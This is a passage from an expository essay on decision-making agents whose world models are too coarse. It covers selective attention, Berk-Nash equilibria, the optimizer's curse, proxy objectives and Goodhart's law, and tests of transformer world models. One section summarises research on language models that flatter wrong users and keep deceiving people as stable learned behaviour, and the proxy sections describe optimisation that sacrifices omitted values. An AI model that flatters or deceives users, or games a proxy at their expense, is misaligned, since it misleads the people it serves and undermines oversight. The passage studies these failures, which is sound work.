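An agent whose records are uninformative may be able to pay for a check, such as an audit by someone with better data. Suppose it will make *T* more decisions and has a fallback rule to use if its abstraction is inadequate. Choosing wrongly between its usual rule and the fallback costs *r* per decision, whichever way the mistake goes. Without a check, the agent chooses wrongly with probability (1 − TV)/2 at best, so its expected loss is

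(*Tr*/2)(1 − TV).

A perfect check removes this loss, so it is worth at most the size of the loss. With *T* = 100, *r* = 0.1 and TV = 0.6, the check is worth 2. It would be worth 5 if the records provided no evidence, and 0 if they settled the question.

An imperfect check is worth *Tr* times the amount by which it lowers the error rate. If it lowered the rate from 20% to 5% in this example, it would be worth 1.5.

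The formula assumes a finite, known list of environments, equal prior chances that the abstraction is adequate or inadequate, and an abstraction that stays fixed. It also assumes that someone supplies the fallback rule and that both kinds of mistake lose the same number of cures, which isn't true in the clinic. Suppose a free gene test is available, and the fallback is to give A to non-carriers and B to carriers. Ignoring the gene when it matters loses ten cures per hundred patients, but using the fallback when the gene doesn't matter loses only about three. With no evidence either way, the agent should use the fallback, which loses about 1.6 cures per hundred on average. A check is then worth at most 1.6 cures per hundred patients, whereas the formula with *r* = 0.1 would give 5.

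Gathering evidence can also make the agent do worse on its objective. Huang studies agents that collect evidence while they work and stop once their chance of error is low enough. Suppose the original clinic's agent can learn only by giving patients A twice, and wants an error rate of at most 1% in both clinics. It needs at least 45 patients on average, because each adds about 0.10 to the expected log-likelihood ratio and the total has to reach about 4.5. Giving A twice produces 0.2 fewer cures per patient than the doctor's policy, so the agent loses about nine cures before it can conclude that its model is too coarse.

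### Evidence the agent never looks at

These limits apply to agents that make full use of their records. An agent can also fail because it never records the relevant evidence, or never examines it. Schwartzstein (2009), in *Selective Attention and Learning*, models a person who records a variable only if they think it is likely enough to matter. In the main example, a student is trying to predict who will be friendly. Everyone is friendly during recreation and nobody is friendly at work, but the student meets professors mostly at work:

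| | Professors | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings at work | 25% | 25% |
| Meetings during recreation | 10% | 40% |

A student who records only occupations finds that professors are friendly in 10 of 35 meetings (29%) and other people in 40 of 65 (62%). The student concludes that professors are less friendly. Occupation actually makes no difference, but it appears to because the student ignored the variable that does.

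This mistake can last forever. Suppose the student records the setting of a meeting only if it seems more than 20% likely to matter, and initially puts the chance at 10%. The setting is then blank in every record. The student treats the blank as a value that never changes, so the records contain no evidence about whether the setting matters, and the estimate stays at 10%. Even for a more sophisticated student, unexplained variation in friendliness is only weak evidence of a missing variable, since single outcomes vary just as much in the second clinic as in the original one.

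Schwartzstein also considers a person whose attention fluctuates at random. This person sometimes records the setting despite doubting that it matters, and eventually learns that it does. The speed of learning depends on how hard the observations are to explain without the setting, which is different from how inaccurate the person's predictions have been. An agent could use this result by recording a random sample of the details its model treats as irrelevant.

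Keeping all the data isn't enough if the agent sees no reason to analyze them. *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) models people who can look up any past information they think is useful but ignore the rest. Suppose half of all colds clear up quickly with or without a certain medicine, but a patient is certain that only 20% do so without it. The patient tracks recoveries with the medicine and correctly finds that half are quick. The patient values a quick recovery at $30, so the medicine seems to be worth 0.3 × $30 = $9, and the patient keeps buying it for $6. Counting the quick recoveries without the medicine would reveal the mistake, but the patient sees no need to do so.

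The patient would be better off being less certain about how often colds clear up without medicine, because they would then have a reason to keep count and could discover the error. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues cite an experiment on base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is. Participants who knew some of the relevant rates in advance were less likely to correct this tendency than those who had to learn the rates from experience.

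The same reasoning explains why a model that is too coarse can last longer than one that is too fine. An agent that suspects a patient's month of birth matters will compare cure rates by month and find no real difference, whereas an agent that assumes genes don't matter will never make the comparison that would prove it wrong. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues find that models that leave out a useful signal can persist whatever the person's goals. Unnecessary distinctions are easier to detect, as long as the person is unsure how useful they are and has some reason to find out.

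A business can overlook an error in this way. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues discuss a bagel seller who baked sensible quantities but charged the wrong prices. The economist Steven Levitt identified the pricing mistake from the seller's own data. A seller whose profits match expectations at the current price may see no reason to ask what would happen at a different one. The clinic's agent likewise has no reason to sort its patients by gene, because its forecasts match its results.

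Schwartzstein's student gives the truth some probability, but too little to start recording the setting. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the person gives the truth no probability. Someone who gave it even a tiny probability and paid attention to everything that might be useful would eventually discover the error. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues use zero probability as a simplified way to describe people who would need to see some benefit before making even a small effort.

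### What seaweed farmers did not notice

Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014), in *Learning Through Noticing*, tested this kind of explanation on seaweed farmers in Indonesia. The farmers cut seaweed from the last harvest into pieces called pods, tied the pods to lines in shallow water, and harvested them after about five weeks. They had farmed seaweed for an average of 18 years, with many harvests a year, so they had plenty of experience to learn from.

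The researchers surveyed 489 farmers. Only 1% couldn't say how far apart their lines were, but 86% couldn't say how large their pods were, and 87% wouldn't guess the best size. The researchers then ran trials with 117 of them on their own plots. Sixty-five farmers cut pods as usual, and the researchers sorted the pods into small, medium and large before planting them. The other 52 planted pods of specified weights, some outside their usual range.

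The researchers estimated that the typical farmer in the sorting trial could have earned 7% more by always using the best of their three usual pod sizes. In the trial with specified weights, the estimated gain was 38%. Both figures are projections from the trial harvests, since the researchers didn't measure what farmers later earned. The farmers did much better on spacing, which they did pay attention to. They planted pods about 15 centimeters apart on average, and for 80% of the farmers tested, this was better than 20 centimeters.

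The farmers helped with the trials and saw the raw results, but on average this did not significantly change their methods. The researchers then gave each farmer a table showing which size had done best on their own plot. About two months later, the share of farmers who reported changing their methods was 16 percentage points higher than in the control group, where it was 11%. Their pods were also about 7 grams heavier than the control group's, which averaged 95 grams.

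The evidence that the tables caused the change is moderate. The 7-gram increase was significant only at the 10% level, and not even at that level when the analysis allowed for fixed differences between farmers. The change in pod size after the tables differed significantly from the change after the trial alone. However, the farmers whose tables recommended larger pods had already increased their pod size before receiving the tables, so some may have learned from the trial itself.

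Still, a lack of experience doesn't easily explain why the farmers knew more about spacing than about pod size. Their ordinary harvests already contained enough variation in pod size for them to find a better one. They lacked a comparison of yields by size, which they got from people who already suspected that size mattered. The larger gain from unfamiliar sizes shows a different problem, because some of the useful evidence didn't exist until somebody tried those sizes.

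### Actions that support the wrong model

An agent's choices also determine what data it gets. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe where this can lead if none of the agent's candidate models is true. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, two conditions hold:

1. The agent's behavior is optimal given its beliefs.
2. The agent believes only in the candidates that best fit the data its behavior produces, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence.

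A Bayesian learner with fixed data also ends up with the closest candidates, but here the agent's actions affect which candidates are closest. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behavior converges, it converges to an equilibrium of this kind.

One of their examples builds on a story told by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. An instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticizes the performance, and then watches the student perform again. Both scores are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so feedback has no effect. A very good score usually comes before a worse one, and a very bad score before a better one, because extreme scores are rare. The instructor's model leaves this out and predicts that the next score will be the current score plus a fixed effect of praise or criticism, plus noise.

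The instructor wants the next score to be high but dislikes giving dishonest feedback. Suppose that criticizing an above-average score, or praising a below-average one, costs the instructor 1.8 times the score's distance from average. An equilibrium then develops as follows:

- The instructor starts by giving honest feedback. Scores rise by an average of 0.8 after criticism and fall by 0.8 after praise, so criticism seems to be better by 1.6.
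- This apparent benefit is large enough to justify criticizing scores up to 1.6/1.8 = 0.89 above average.
- Now only very good scores earn praise, and scores fall even further after it, so praise looks even worse.
- The process settles when the instructor criticizes every score up to about 1 above average. That is 84% of all scores, and criticism seems to be better by about 1.8.

The instructor's belief now fits the data better than any other belief the model allows, so more data of the same kind would only make the instructor more certain. If the instructor chose between praise and criticism by tossing a coin, scores would not change on average after either, and criticism would no longer appear to help. But tossing a coin for only a few students would barely change the belief, because the instructor's model would combine their scores with all the others.

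The instructor could still find that the model is wrong. It predicts that changes in score after criticism have a variance of 1, but the true variance is about 1.6, and an absolute check would reveal the difference. So the agent's own experience contains the evidence in this case, but learning by Bayes' rule within the model doesn't use it.

The agent's behavior may also never settle down. Esponda and Pouzo cite a 1991 example by Yaw Nyarko in which a monopolist has a wrong model of demand. Whatever price the monopolist charges, the resulting sales make a different price look better, so no single price is stable.

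### Language models as agents with wrong models

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies a broader version of this theory to language models to explain why certain faults persist despite training. One such fault is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. In this account, the language model has a wrong model of people that doesn't distinguish approval from accuracy, so it treats answers that users like for being correct the same as answers they like for agreeing with them. Flattering answers earn approval, which supports the language model's belief that they are good answers.

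Their method finds all the behaviors that could persist in this way, including those that keep changing. It starts with the set of all possible actions and keeps only those that would be optimal under some belief that best fits the data from some mixture of actions in the set. It then repeats this step with the actions that remain. Under the theory's assumptions, an agent's long-run behavior can include only the actions that are never removed. Xu and colleagues therefore count a system as guaranteed safe only if all of these actions are safe.

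They conclude that, depending on the rewards, sycophancy can be stable or can alternate with better behavior. They also argue that an agent may keep deceiving people even when the real risk is high, if its candidate models misrepresent that risk. Larger penalties might not help then, and developers would have to change which beliefs the agent can form. Similarly, no reward for cures will lead the clinic's agent to treat patients by gene if its model can't represent the gene.

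Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six language models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They report that maps of the models' behavior under different conditions matched the predictions. Safe behavior appeared only within narrow ranges of rewards, surrounded by large regions of stable misbehavior.

These results support the theory's predictions about behavior, but they don't show that its explanation is correct. The theory assumes a Bayesian learner that acts optimally on its beliefs in the long run, and it isn't clear that language models learn or choose in this way. A system that repeated whichever kind of answer had earned more reward could also switch abruptly as the rewards changed, without having any beliefs about users. Stronger evidence would come from changing how a language model represents approval and accuracy while keeping its rewards the same. If the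 theory is right, the model's sycophancy should then change in the predicted way.

### Searching for what the model lacks

An agent might escape such traps if it suspects that its model is missing something. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø have modeled decision makers who know that they may be unaware of some outcomes. These decision makers can't describe the missing outcomes, but they can assign a probability to discovering one and take it into account when they choose.

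Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, study how an agent could learn when it faces a Markov decision process but doesn't know all the actions available to it. The agent has an "explore" action, which doesn't change the state of the world but may reveal a new action. For example, a person playing an unfamiliar video game explores by pressing buttons to see what they do, and a mathematician explores by looking for new ways to prove a theorem.

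Whether the agent can learn to act almost optimally depends on its chance of discovering something each time it explores. Halpern and colleagues show that if this chance is too low, no algorithm can guarantee success. If it is somewhat higher, the agent can succeed but may need exponential time. If it is high enough, polynomial time is enough.

For example, suppose one useful action remains to be found, and let *D*(*t*) be the chance of finding it on attempt *t* if all earlier attempts have failed. The chance of still missing it after *n* attempts is (1 − *D*(1)) × (1 − *D*(2)) × … × (1 − *D*(*n*)). As long as no single attempt is certain to succeed, this product shrinks to zero exactly when the sum of all the *D*(*t*) is infinite. The table shows four cases:

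| Chance of discovery on attempt *t* | Attempts for a 95% chance of success | Attempts for a 99% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 5% every time | 59 | 90 |
| 1/(*t* + 1) | 19 | 99 |
| 1 − ln(*t* + 1)/ln(*t* + 2) | About a million | About 10³⁰ |
| 1/(*t* + 1)² | Impossible | Impossible |

In the last row, the agent has a 25% chance of success on its first attempt, but its chances then fall so quickly that half the time it never finds the action, however long it searches.

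When learning is possible, the agent can use a modified version of R-MAX. The original algorithm treats any action the agent hasn't tried often enough as leading to the highest possible reward, so the agent has a strong incentive to try everything. The modified version also has the agent look for actions it doesn't know about, and it works even if the agent doesn't know how many there are. When learning is impossible, knowing that number doesn't help. Halpern and colleagues give the example of a mathematician who knows that a proof of a famous conjecture would be very valuable but doesn't know how to find it.

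The clinic's agent could explore by ordering laboratory tests it has never used. If it had a list of 20,000 genes and knew that one of them mattered, its search would have to end, because each gene it ruled out would make the next more likely to be the right one. The new records would contain the distinction, so the agent could then solve the clinic's problem from its own experience.

But in this theory, finding a distinction is harder than finding an action. The explore action reveals a new action as soon as it succeeds, whereas a gene test doesn't show whether the gene matters. The clinic would have to test many patients and compare their cure rates by gene and drug, and with thousands of genes to try, some would seem important by chance. The algorithm also needs the probabilities of discovery, which an agent may have no good way to estimate. An agent that searches for a long time and finds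 nothing may not be able to tell whether nothing is left to find or it has been looking in the wrong place.

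## Does a model that passed its tests stay adequate once the agent optimizes?

An agent normally tests its model on data from its earlier behavior. Optimizing changes that behavior, which can change what the model's cells contain.

Suppose the clinic has always given everyone drug B. A hundred new patients arrive each week, a quarter of them carriers, and anyone who isn't cured comes back the following week. B works equally well for carriers and non-carriers, so carriers remain a quarter of all patients. In a small trial, drug A cures 72.5% of the patients who take it. The model's forecasts for both drugs are accurate, and knowing a patient's past results with B wouldn't improve the forecasts, so the model passes its tests.

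The agent then switches everyone to A. A cures most non-carriers, who don't return, and fails with most carriers, who do:

| Time since the switch | Patients that week | Carriers among them | Cured by A | Model's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 167 | 25% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Second week | 146 | 40% | 62% | 72.5% |
| Third week | 155 | 46% | 58% | 72.5% |
| Long run | 208 | 60% | 48% | 72.5% |

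In the third week, carriers rise above 3/7 of patients (about 43%), the share above which B is the better drug. In the long run, the clinic gives 208 treatments a week to cure 100 people. It would need 167 if everyone got B, and 125 if a doctor chose each patient's drug by gene.

An agent that kept updating its estimates of the cure rates would notice the decline and could go back to B. The share of patients who are carriers would then fall back to 25%, and a new trial would again favor A. Like Nyarko's monopolist in the previous section, the agent might never settle on a choice.

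The same process can spoil a nearly adequate model. If only 5% of new patients were carriers, merging the two groups would at first lose two cures per hundred treatments. After the switch to A, carriers would eventually make up 19% of patients, and the loss would rise to almost eight per hundred.

Even when the patients stay the same, a model that passed its tests can become inadequate once the agent optimizes. Optimization favors actions whose value the model happens to overestimate, and it can sacrifice anything the objective leaves out.

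### The highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose ten drugs each cure 60% of patients, and the agent has tried each one on 24 people. Its estimates of the cure rates are typically off by about ten percentage points, and are as likely to be too high as too low. The agent chooses the drug with the highest estimate. That estimate averages about 75%, but the drug still cures only 60% of patients.

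James Smith and Robert Winkler described this effect, the optimizer's curse, in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that it can occur whenever estimates are noisy, even if each one is correct on average. Let "chosen" be the option with the highest estimate and "best" the option with the highest true value. Then

estimate(chosen) − value(chosen) ≥ estimate(chosen) − value(best) ≥ estimate(best) − value(best).

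The first step holds because no option is worth more than the best one, and the second holds because no option has a higher estimate than the chosen one. The last difference averages zero, so the chosen option's estimate can't be too low on average.

The overestimate grows with the number of options. If all options are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the overestimate averages 0.56 standard errors with two options, 1.54 with ten and about 3.24 with a thousand. When a planner searches through thousands of plans, the one it picks will therefore probably do worse than estimated. Errors that all the options share do less harm, because they don't affect which option is picked.

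The curse is weaker when the options differ more. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give these results for three options with evenly spaced true values:

| Gap between neighboring options, in standard errors | Average overestimate, in standard errors | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

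The original paper had an overestimate of only 0.22 for a gap of one, because of an error in the simulation.

An overestimate doesn't always lead to a worse choice. If the agent knows equally little about every drug, the one with the highest estimate is still the best choice. But the highest estimate can mislead when the agent knows much less about some drugs than others. Suppose cure rates for this disease vary around 60% with a standard deviation of five points. An established drug has an estimate of 66% with a standard error of two points, and a new drug has an estimate of 75% with a standard error of ten. Combining each estimate with the overall distribution of cure rates gives about 65% for the established drug and 63% for the new one, so the established drug is the better choice despite its lower estimate.

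Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of Bayesian correction, which removes the curse if the prior is right. Ben-Haim objects that the agent may have no good source for the prior. The agent can at least test the chosen drug on new patients, whose results it didn't use to choose the drug. This would correct an overestimate caused by noise, but it wouldn't reveal that the drug suits only some of the patients.

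### Objectives that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a world where a person values several attributes and improving one eventually takes resources from the others. The agent optimizes a proxy that rewards only some of these attributes, so states that differ only in the omitted attributes get the same score.

In their example, a website that recommends content has four attributes: ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of all four, and limited attention means that their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and quality. Suppose revenue and quality start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and nothing can fall below zero. If the agent shifts resources evenly, the following happens:

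| Stage | Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Until the middle stage, the true value rises along with the proxy, so a test then would support using the proxy. After that, the proxy keeps rising while the true value falls below where it started.

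Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent's optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it and use the freed resources to improve an included attribute. This isn't always harmful, because the minimum may be acceptable and the gains elsewhere may be worth more than the loss.

They also identify when the harm has no limit. Optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds exactly when, for every level, the set of possible states worth at least that much is compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must be either impossible or bad overall. Diminishing returns usually ensure this. But if a unit of revenue were always worth more than the diversity it displaced, giving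 up diversity for revenue would never become a mistake.

One remedy is for a person to keep revising the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value gained per unit of resources when the attribute is increased slightly. At the start of the example, revenue and quality are seven times as sensitive as the other two attributes, so the proxy should reward them. By the middle stage, all four are equally sensitive and the person should stop the agent. Rewarding the most sensitive attributes guarantees improvement as long as each change is small and the agent doesn't waste resources. An agent that might waste resources could do great damage before the first review, so the only safe choice is to leave it switched off.

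Another remedy is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is difficult if nobody has a complete list of them. In the earlier dosing example, the agent can't hold liver damage constant because its model has no variable for it.

### Stopping before the true reward falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) point out in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that a reward learned from examples can be accurate on its training data and still lead to bad behavior, because the agent moves away from those data as it optimizes. In the dosing example, a learned reward that overrated only one of the doctors' 1,000 schedules, by one cure, would have an average error of a thousandth of a cure. But if that schedule ranked first, an agent that maximized the learned reward would choose it and lose about one cure per patient.

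Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become unreliable when people use it as a target. To see how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues generated small decision problems, such as grids and trees, with random true rewards and a range of proxies for each. As they optimized the proxy harder, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. So the effect can occur without a specially chosen example, but it could be much more or less common with real proxies.

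They explain this geometrically, describing each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all policies fill a solid with flat faces. The return is the sum of each frequency times its reward, so it rises at a constant rate in one direction. The proxy and the true reward each have such a direction.

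An agent that starts inside the solid first moves straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the agent reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and move along it. Its new direction may be more than 90 degrees from the true reward's, in which case the true reward falls.

Karwowski and colleagues use this to work out when to stop. Let θ be the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, and let φ be the angle between the agent's next step and the proxy. The true reward could be as much as φ + θ away from the step, so the step could reduce it if φ + θ is more than 90 degrees. This is the same as

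cos φ < sin θ.

Here cos φ is the proxy's gain per unit of distance, as a share of what it would gain by moving straight in its own direction. If θ is 30 degrees, the agent should stop when this share falls below one half. On a path of steepest ascent, the share never rises, so later steps are no safer. Stopping at that point gives the best worst-case result of any policy along the path.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops the optimization as soon as any possible true reward might fall. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Like a limit on how far an agent may move from a reference policy, the rule depends on a number, θ, that the agent may not know. If the assumed θ is too small, the agent can do as badly as it would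 without the rule.

To apply the rule to its cells, an agent would also have to assume that each action has a fixed average reward in each cell. In the clinic where uncured patients return, A's average result gets worse the more the agent uses A, so no value of θ describes the error.

### Habits that hide a distinction

An agent's behavior can also make a distinction seem unnecessary. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. In their main example, an agent in a maze sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to reach the goal of the same color at the far end. It loses 0.1 points per step, gains 1 point at the correct goal and loses 1 point at the wrong one.

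The agent learns to take one path after a green signal and another after a purple one. From then on, its location reveals which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal and still reach the correct goal. Its location also predicts the next reward as accurately as its full history would. Location alone would therefore pass a Markov test on the agent's own data.

Suau and colleagues then added ice that makes the agent slip from one path to the other. The agent now heads for the wrong goal because its location no longer matches the signal it saw. During training, the cell "on the green path" contained only agents that had seen green, but now it contains agents that saw purple. Both paths are familiar from training, so a detector that checked only location would give no warning.

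Their formal definition compares two predictions for a cell. One covers the states the agent reaches by following its policy, and the other covers every state in the cell, however the agent got there. If the predictions differ, the policy confounds the abstraction. At the green goal, for example, the policy always earns 1 point, but an agent placed there could earn or lose a point, depending on the signal.

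The researchers compared two learning algorithms in this maze and two other small grid worlds. PPO learns only from its current policy's data. At first it improved both in the original worlds and in altered versions that forced it off its usual path, but it did worse in the altered versions once it had settled on one route. DQN, which also learns from stored data from its earlier policies, performed optimally in both versions. In the maze, DQN did worse in the altered version when it could store only the last 10,000 steps instead of 100,000.

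More varied behavior helped. DQN worked with the smaller store if it took a random action 10% of the time, and PPO kept its performance in the maze when random actions replaced 20% of its choices. Random noise wasn't enough in one of the other worlds. Suau and colleagues caution that they don't have a complete solution and that their experiments don't show how common the problem is in realistic settings.

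These results suggest testing a model on data from many policies, including ones the agent wouldn't normally follow. The clinic could have done this by giving A to the same patients several times during its trial. The repeat visits would have revealed the two groups before the agent switched everyone to A.

### What sequence models learn from routes and games

Researchers have found similar faults in transformers, the neural networks behind most language models. A transformer trained on sequences of moves learns to predict the next move, and a common test of its world model is whether its top prediction is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that this test can reveal little about the world model.

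"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" describes a version of Connect-4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. A move is illegal only when its column is full. With 1,000 rows, a model that ignores the board and always gives each column a probability of 1/7 would predict a legal move in more than 99% of states.

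Vafa and colleagues propose two better tests for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules:

- The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. A model that fails is too fine, because it treats one state as several.
- The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states. It looks at the shortest continuations that are legal after one sequence but not after the other, and checks whether the model separates them. A model that fails is too coarse, because it merges the states.

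The Connect-4 model passes the compression test because it treats all boards alike, but it fails the distinction test completely. It never rules out any continuation, so it can't predict when a column will fill up.

They applied these tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest routes, and another from random walks. The researchers also simulated detours by replacing some of each model's turns with random legal ones, making sure that a route to the destination still existed.

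| Result | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Legal next turns | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Compression test (precision) | 10% | 50% |
| Distinction test (recall) | 20% | 100% |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced | 0% | 74% |

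The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. A few unexpected turns were enough to show that it hadn't learned the map, which tests of its usual task alone would have missed.

When the researchers reconstructed a map from the random-walk model's routes, it included streets that pointed in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers. When they reconstructed a map from correct routes with errors added at the model's error rate, it was much closer to the real one. Occasional errors in following a correct map therefore don't fully explain the model's mistakes.

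The comparison supports the idea that varied experience leads to a better model, but the random-walk model also had over 30 times as many training sequences and about 17 times as many parameters. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because a third model, trained on slightly varied shortest routes, was as large as the random-walk model but produced valid routes less than 5% of the time when detours replaced 10% of its turns. Models of the board game Othello showed the same pattern. One trained on artificial games played almost perfectly after forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

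### Good predictions from the wrong groups

A new objective can reveal a model's faults, as a detour can. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions in new systems, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions.

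Under Newton's law, the gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. A search for a formula that fit the model's answers found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

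Part of this failure is unsurprising. A light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit around a star, so separating planets by mass would do little to improve a model that predicts only orbits. But the formulas also got the effect of distance wrong, even though the model could calculate distances from the positions in its data.

For Othello, the researchers took models that predict legal moves and trained them to reconstruct the board as well. The reconstructed board was often wrong, but its legal moves frequently matched those of the real board. In further tests, the models gave more similar answers for different boards with the same legal moves than for boards with different legal moves. They seem to have grouped boards partly by their legal moves.

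This grouping loses no information needed to name a legal move, but it would be too coarse for judging who is ahead, because two boards can allow the same moves while a different player has more pieces on each. Consistent with this, models that were better at distinguishing different boards and treating identical boards alike also learned such new tasks better.

These experiments test how a model generalizes from new training data, so they don't show that the missing information is absent from the network. A model might store the whole board but not rely on it when it learns a new task. But an agent that has to act on a new objective gets little help from information it doesn't use.

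An agent can even fail to benefit from a perfect model. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let agents try out actions in a simulator before taking them. In four interactive tasks, including box-pushing puzzles and moving objects with a robot arm, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment. Most agents did worse on average with access to it, with the GPT-5 family as the exception. Across these and other tasks, some agents used the simulator less than 1% of the time, and agents misused about 15% of its predictions.

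Qian and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to how agents decide when to simulate, interpret the results and act on them. The agents used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But the study shows that testing a world model without the agent isn't enough to predict how well the agent will act with it.

### The argument from competence

If faulty models fail when routes or objectives change, then an agent that succeeds across many objectives should have a good model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a version of this. They consider an agent that sees the full state of a finite environment with fixed rules, where every state is reachable from every other. The agent pursues goals that consist of up to *n* steps in sequence, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The theorem shows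 that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then work out each transition probability *P* with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, suppose an action has a 72.5% chance of leading to a particular state. If the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 101 steps, an observer can estimate this probability from its choices to within about 7 percentage points. With goals of up to 1,001 steps, the error is at most about 2 points.

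The proof gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, such as making the action succeed at most 70 times in 100 tries or more than 70 times. A competent agent will pick the likelier goal, so its choice shows whether the probability of success is roughly above or below 70%. Repeating this with other thresholds narrows the estimate. The agent's policy must therefore contain information about this probability, whether or not the agent plans with an explicit model.

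In experiments with a random environment of 20 states and five actions, the recovered model became more accurate as the agent learned to achieve longer goals, even though the agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem assumes won't happen. The taxi models fit the same pattern, since the one with the poorer map couldn't cope with detours. Success on many long and varied tasks is therefore better evidence of a sound world model than accurate prediction of the next step.

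But a competent agent's world model can still have important faults. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results need not learn the transition probabilities at all. Even a competent long-term planner can miss rare events. With goals of up to 101 steps and δ = 0.1, the bound on the model's error for an event with a probability of one in a thousand is about five in a thousand. The agent could therefore treat a fatal side effect that rare as impossible and still meet the theorem's conditions.

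The theorem also takes the state description as given. In the original clinic, an agent whose description leaves out the gene could achieve every goal about total cures as reliably as that description allows. Its model would be accurate in the theorem's sense, but the agent would still lose ten cures per hundred patients. Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be equally competent in a world it can only partly observe.

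## What the objective means when one state turns out to be several

The examples so far have taken the clinic's objective as given. A cure was worth 1, and the agent only had to find the drug that produced more cures. But people usually write an objective in the terms of a coarse model, so the objective, like the model, can treat different situations as the same.

Suppose the clinic counts patients as cured when their symptoms are gone, and a new blood test then shows that some of them are still infected. Leaving the gene aside, the results are:

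| Result per 100 patients | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Free of symptoms and infection | 32.5 | 39 |
| Free of symptoms but still infected | 40 | 21 |
| Still ill | 27.5 | 40 |

Drug A is better if "cured" means free of symptoms, and drug B is better if it means free of infection. Let *w* be the value of leaving a patient without symptoms but still infected, where a full recovery is worth 1 and no recovery is worth 0. Drug A is better when *w* is above 0.34. The clinic's objective doesn't specify *w*, and perhaps nobody has thought about it.

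### Consequences that are themselves gambles

The statistician Leonard Savage raised a version of this problem in 1954. His *Foundations of Statistics* (1972) describes a man named Jones who can spend $1,000 on a sedan or a convertible, or keep the money. The convertible will be worth more to Jones if he gets a long vacation somewhere warm, and he will regret buying either car if illness in the family leaves him short of cash. Owning the convertible is therefore a gamble, although Jones's simple list of options treats it as a definite result. Savage calls the simplified problem a small world and the fully detailed one the grand world, in which a small-world consequence is an uncertain prospect.

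A small world can look perfectly orderly and still be misleading. If an agent's choices in it obey Savage's axioms of rational choice, they imply a utility for each consequence and a probability for each event. Savage proves that the utilities always fit the grand world, because each consequence's average value there works as its utility. The probabilities fit only if

E(*f* − *f*′ | *B*) = E(*f* − *f*′)

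for every pair of consequences *f* and *f*′ and every small-world event *B* that can occur. In other words, the average advantage of one consequence over another must not depend on which event occurs.

The condition fails in the clinic if the infection has two equally common strains that nobody can tell apart before treatment:

| | Strain X | Strain Y |
|---|---|---|
| Free of symptoms after A | 60% | 85% |
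| Free of symptoms after B | 90% | 30% |
| Share of symptom-free patients without infection | 80% | 20% |

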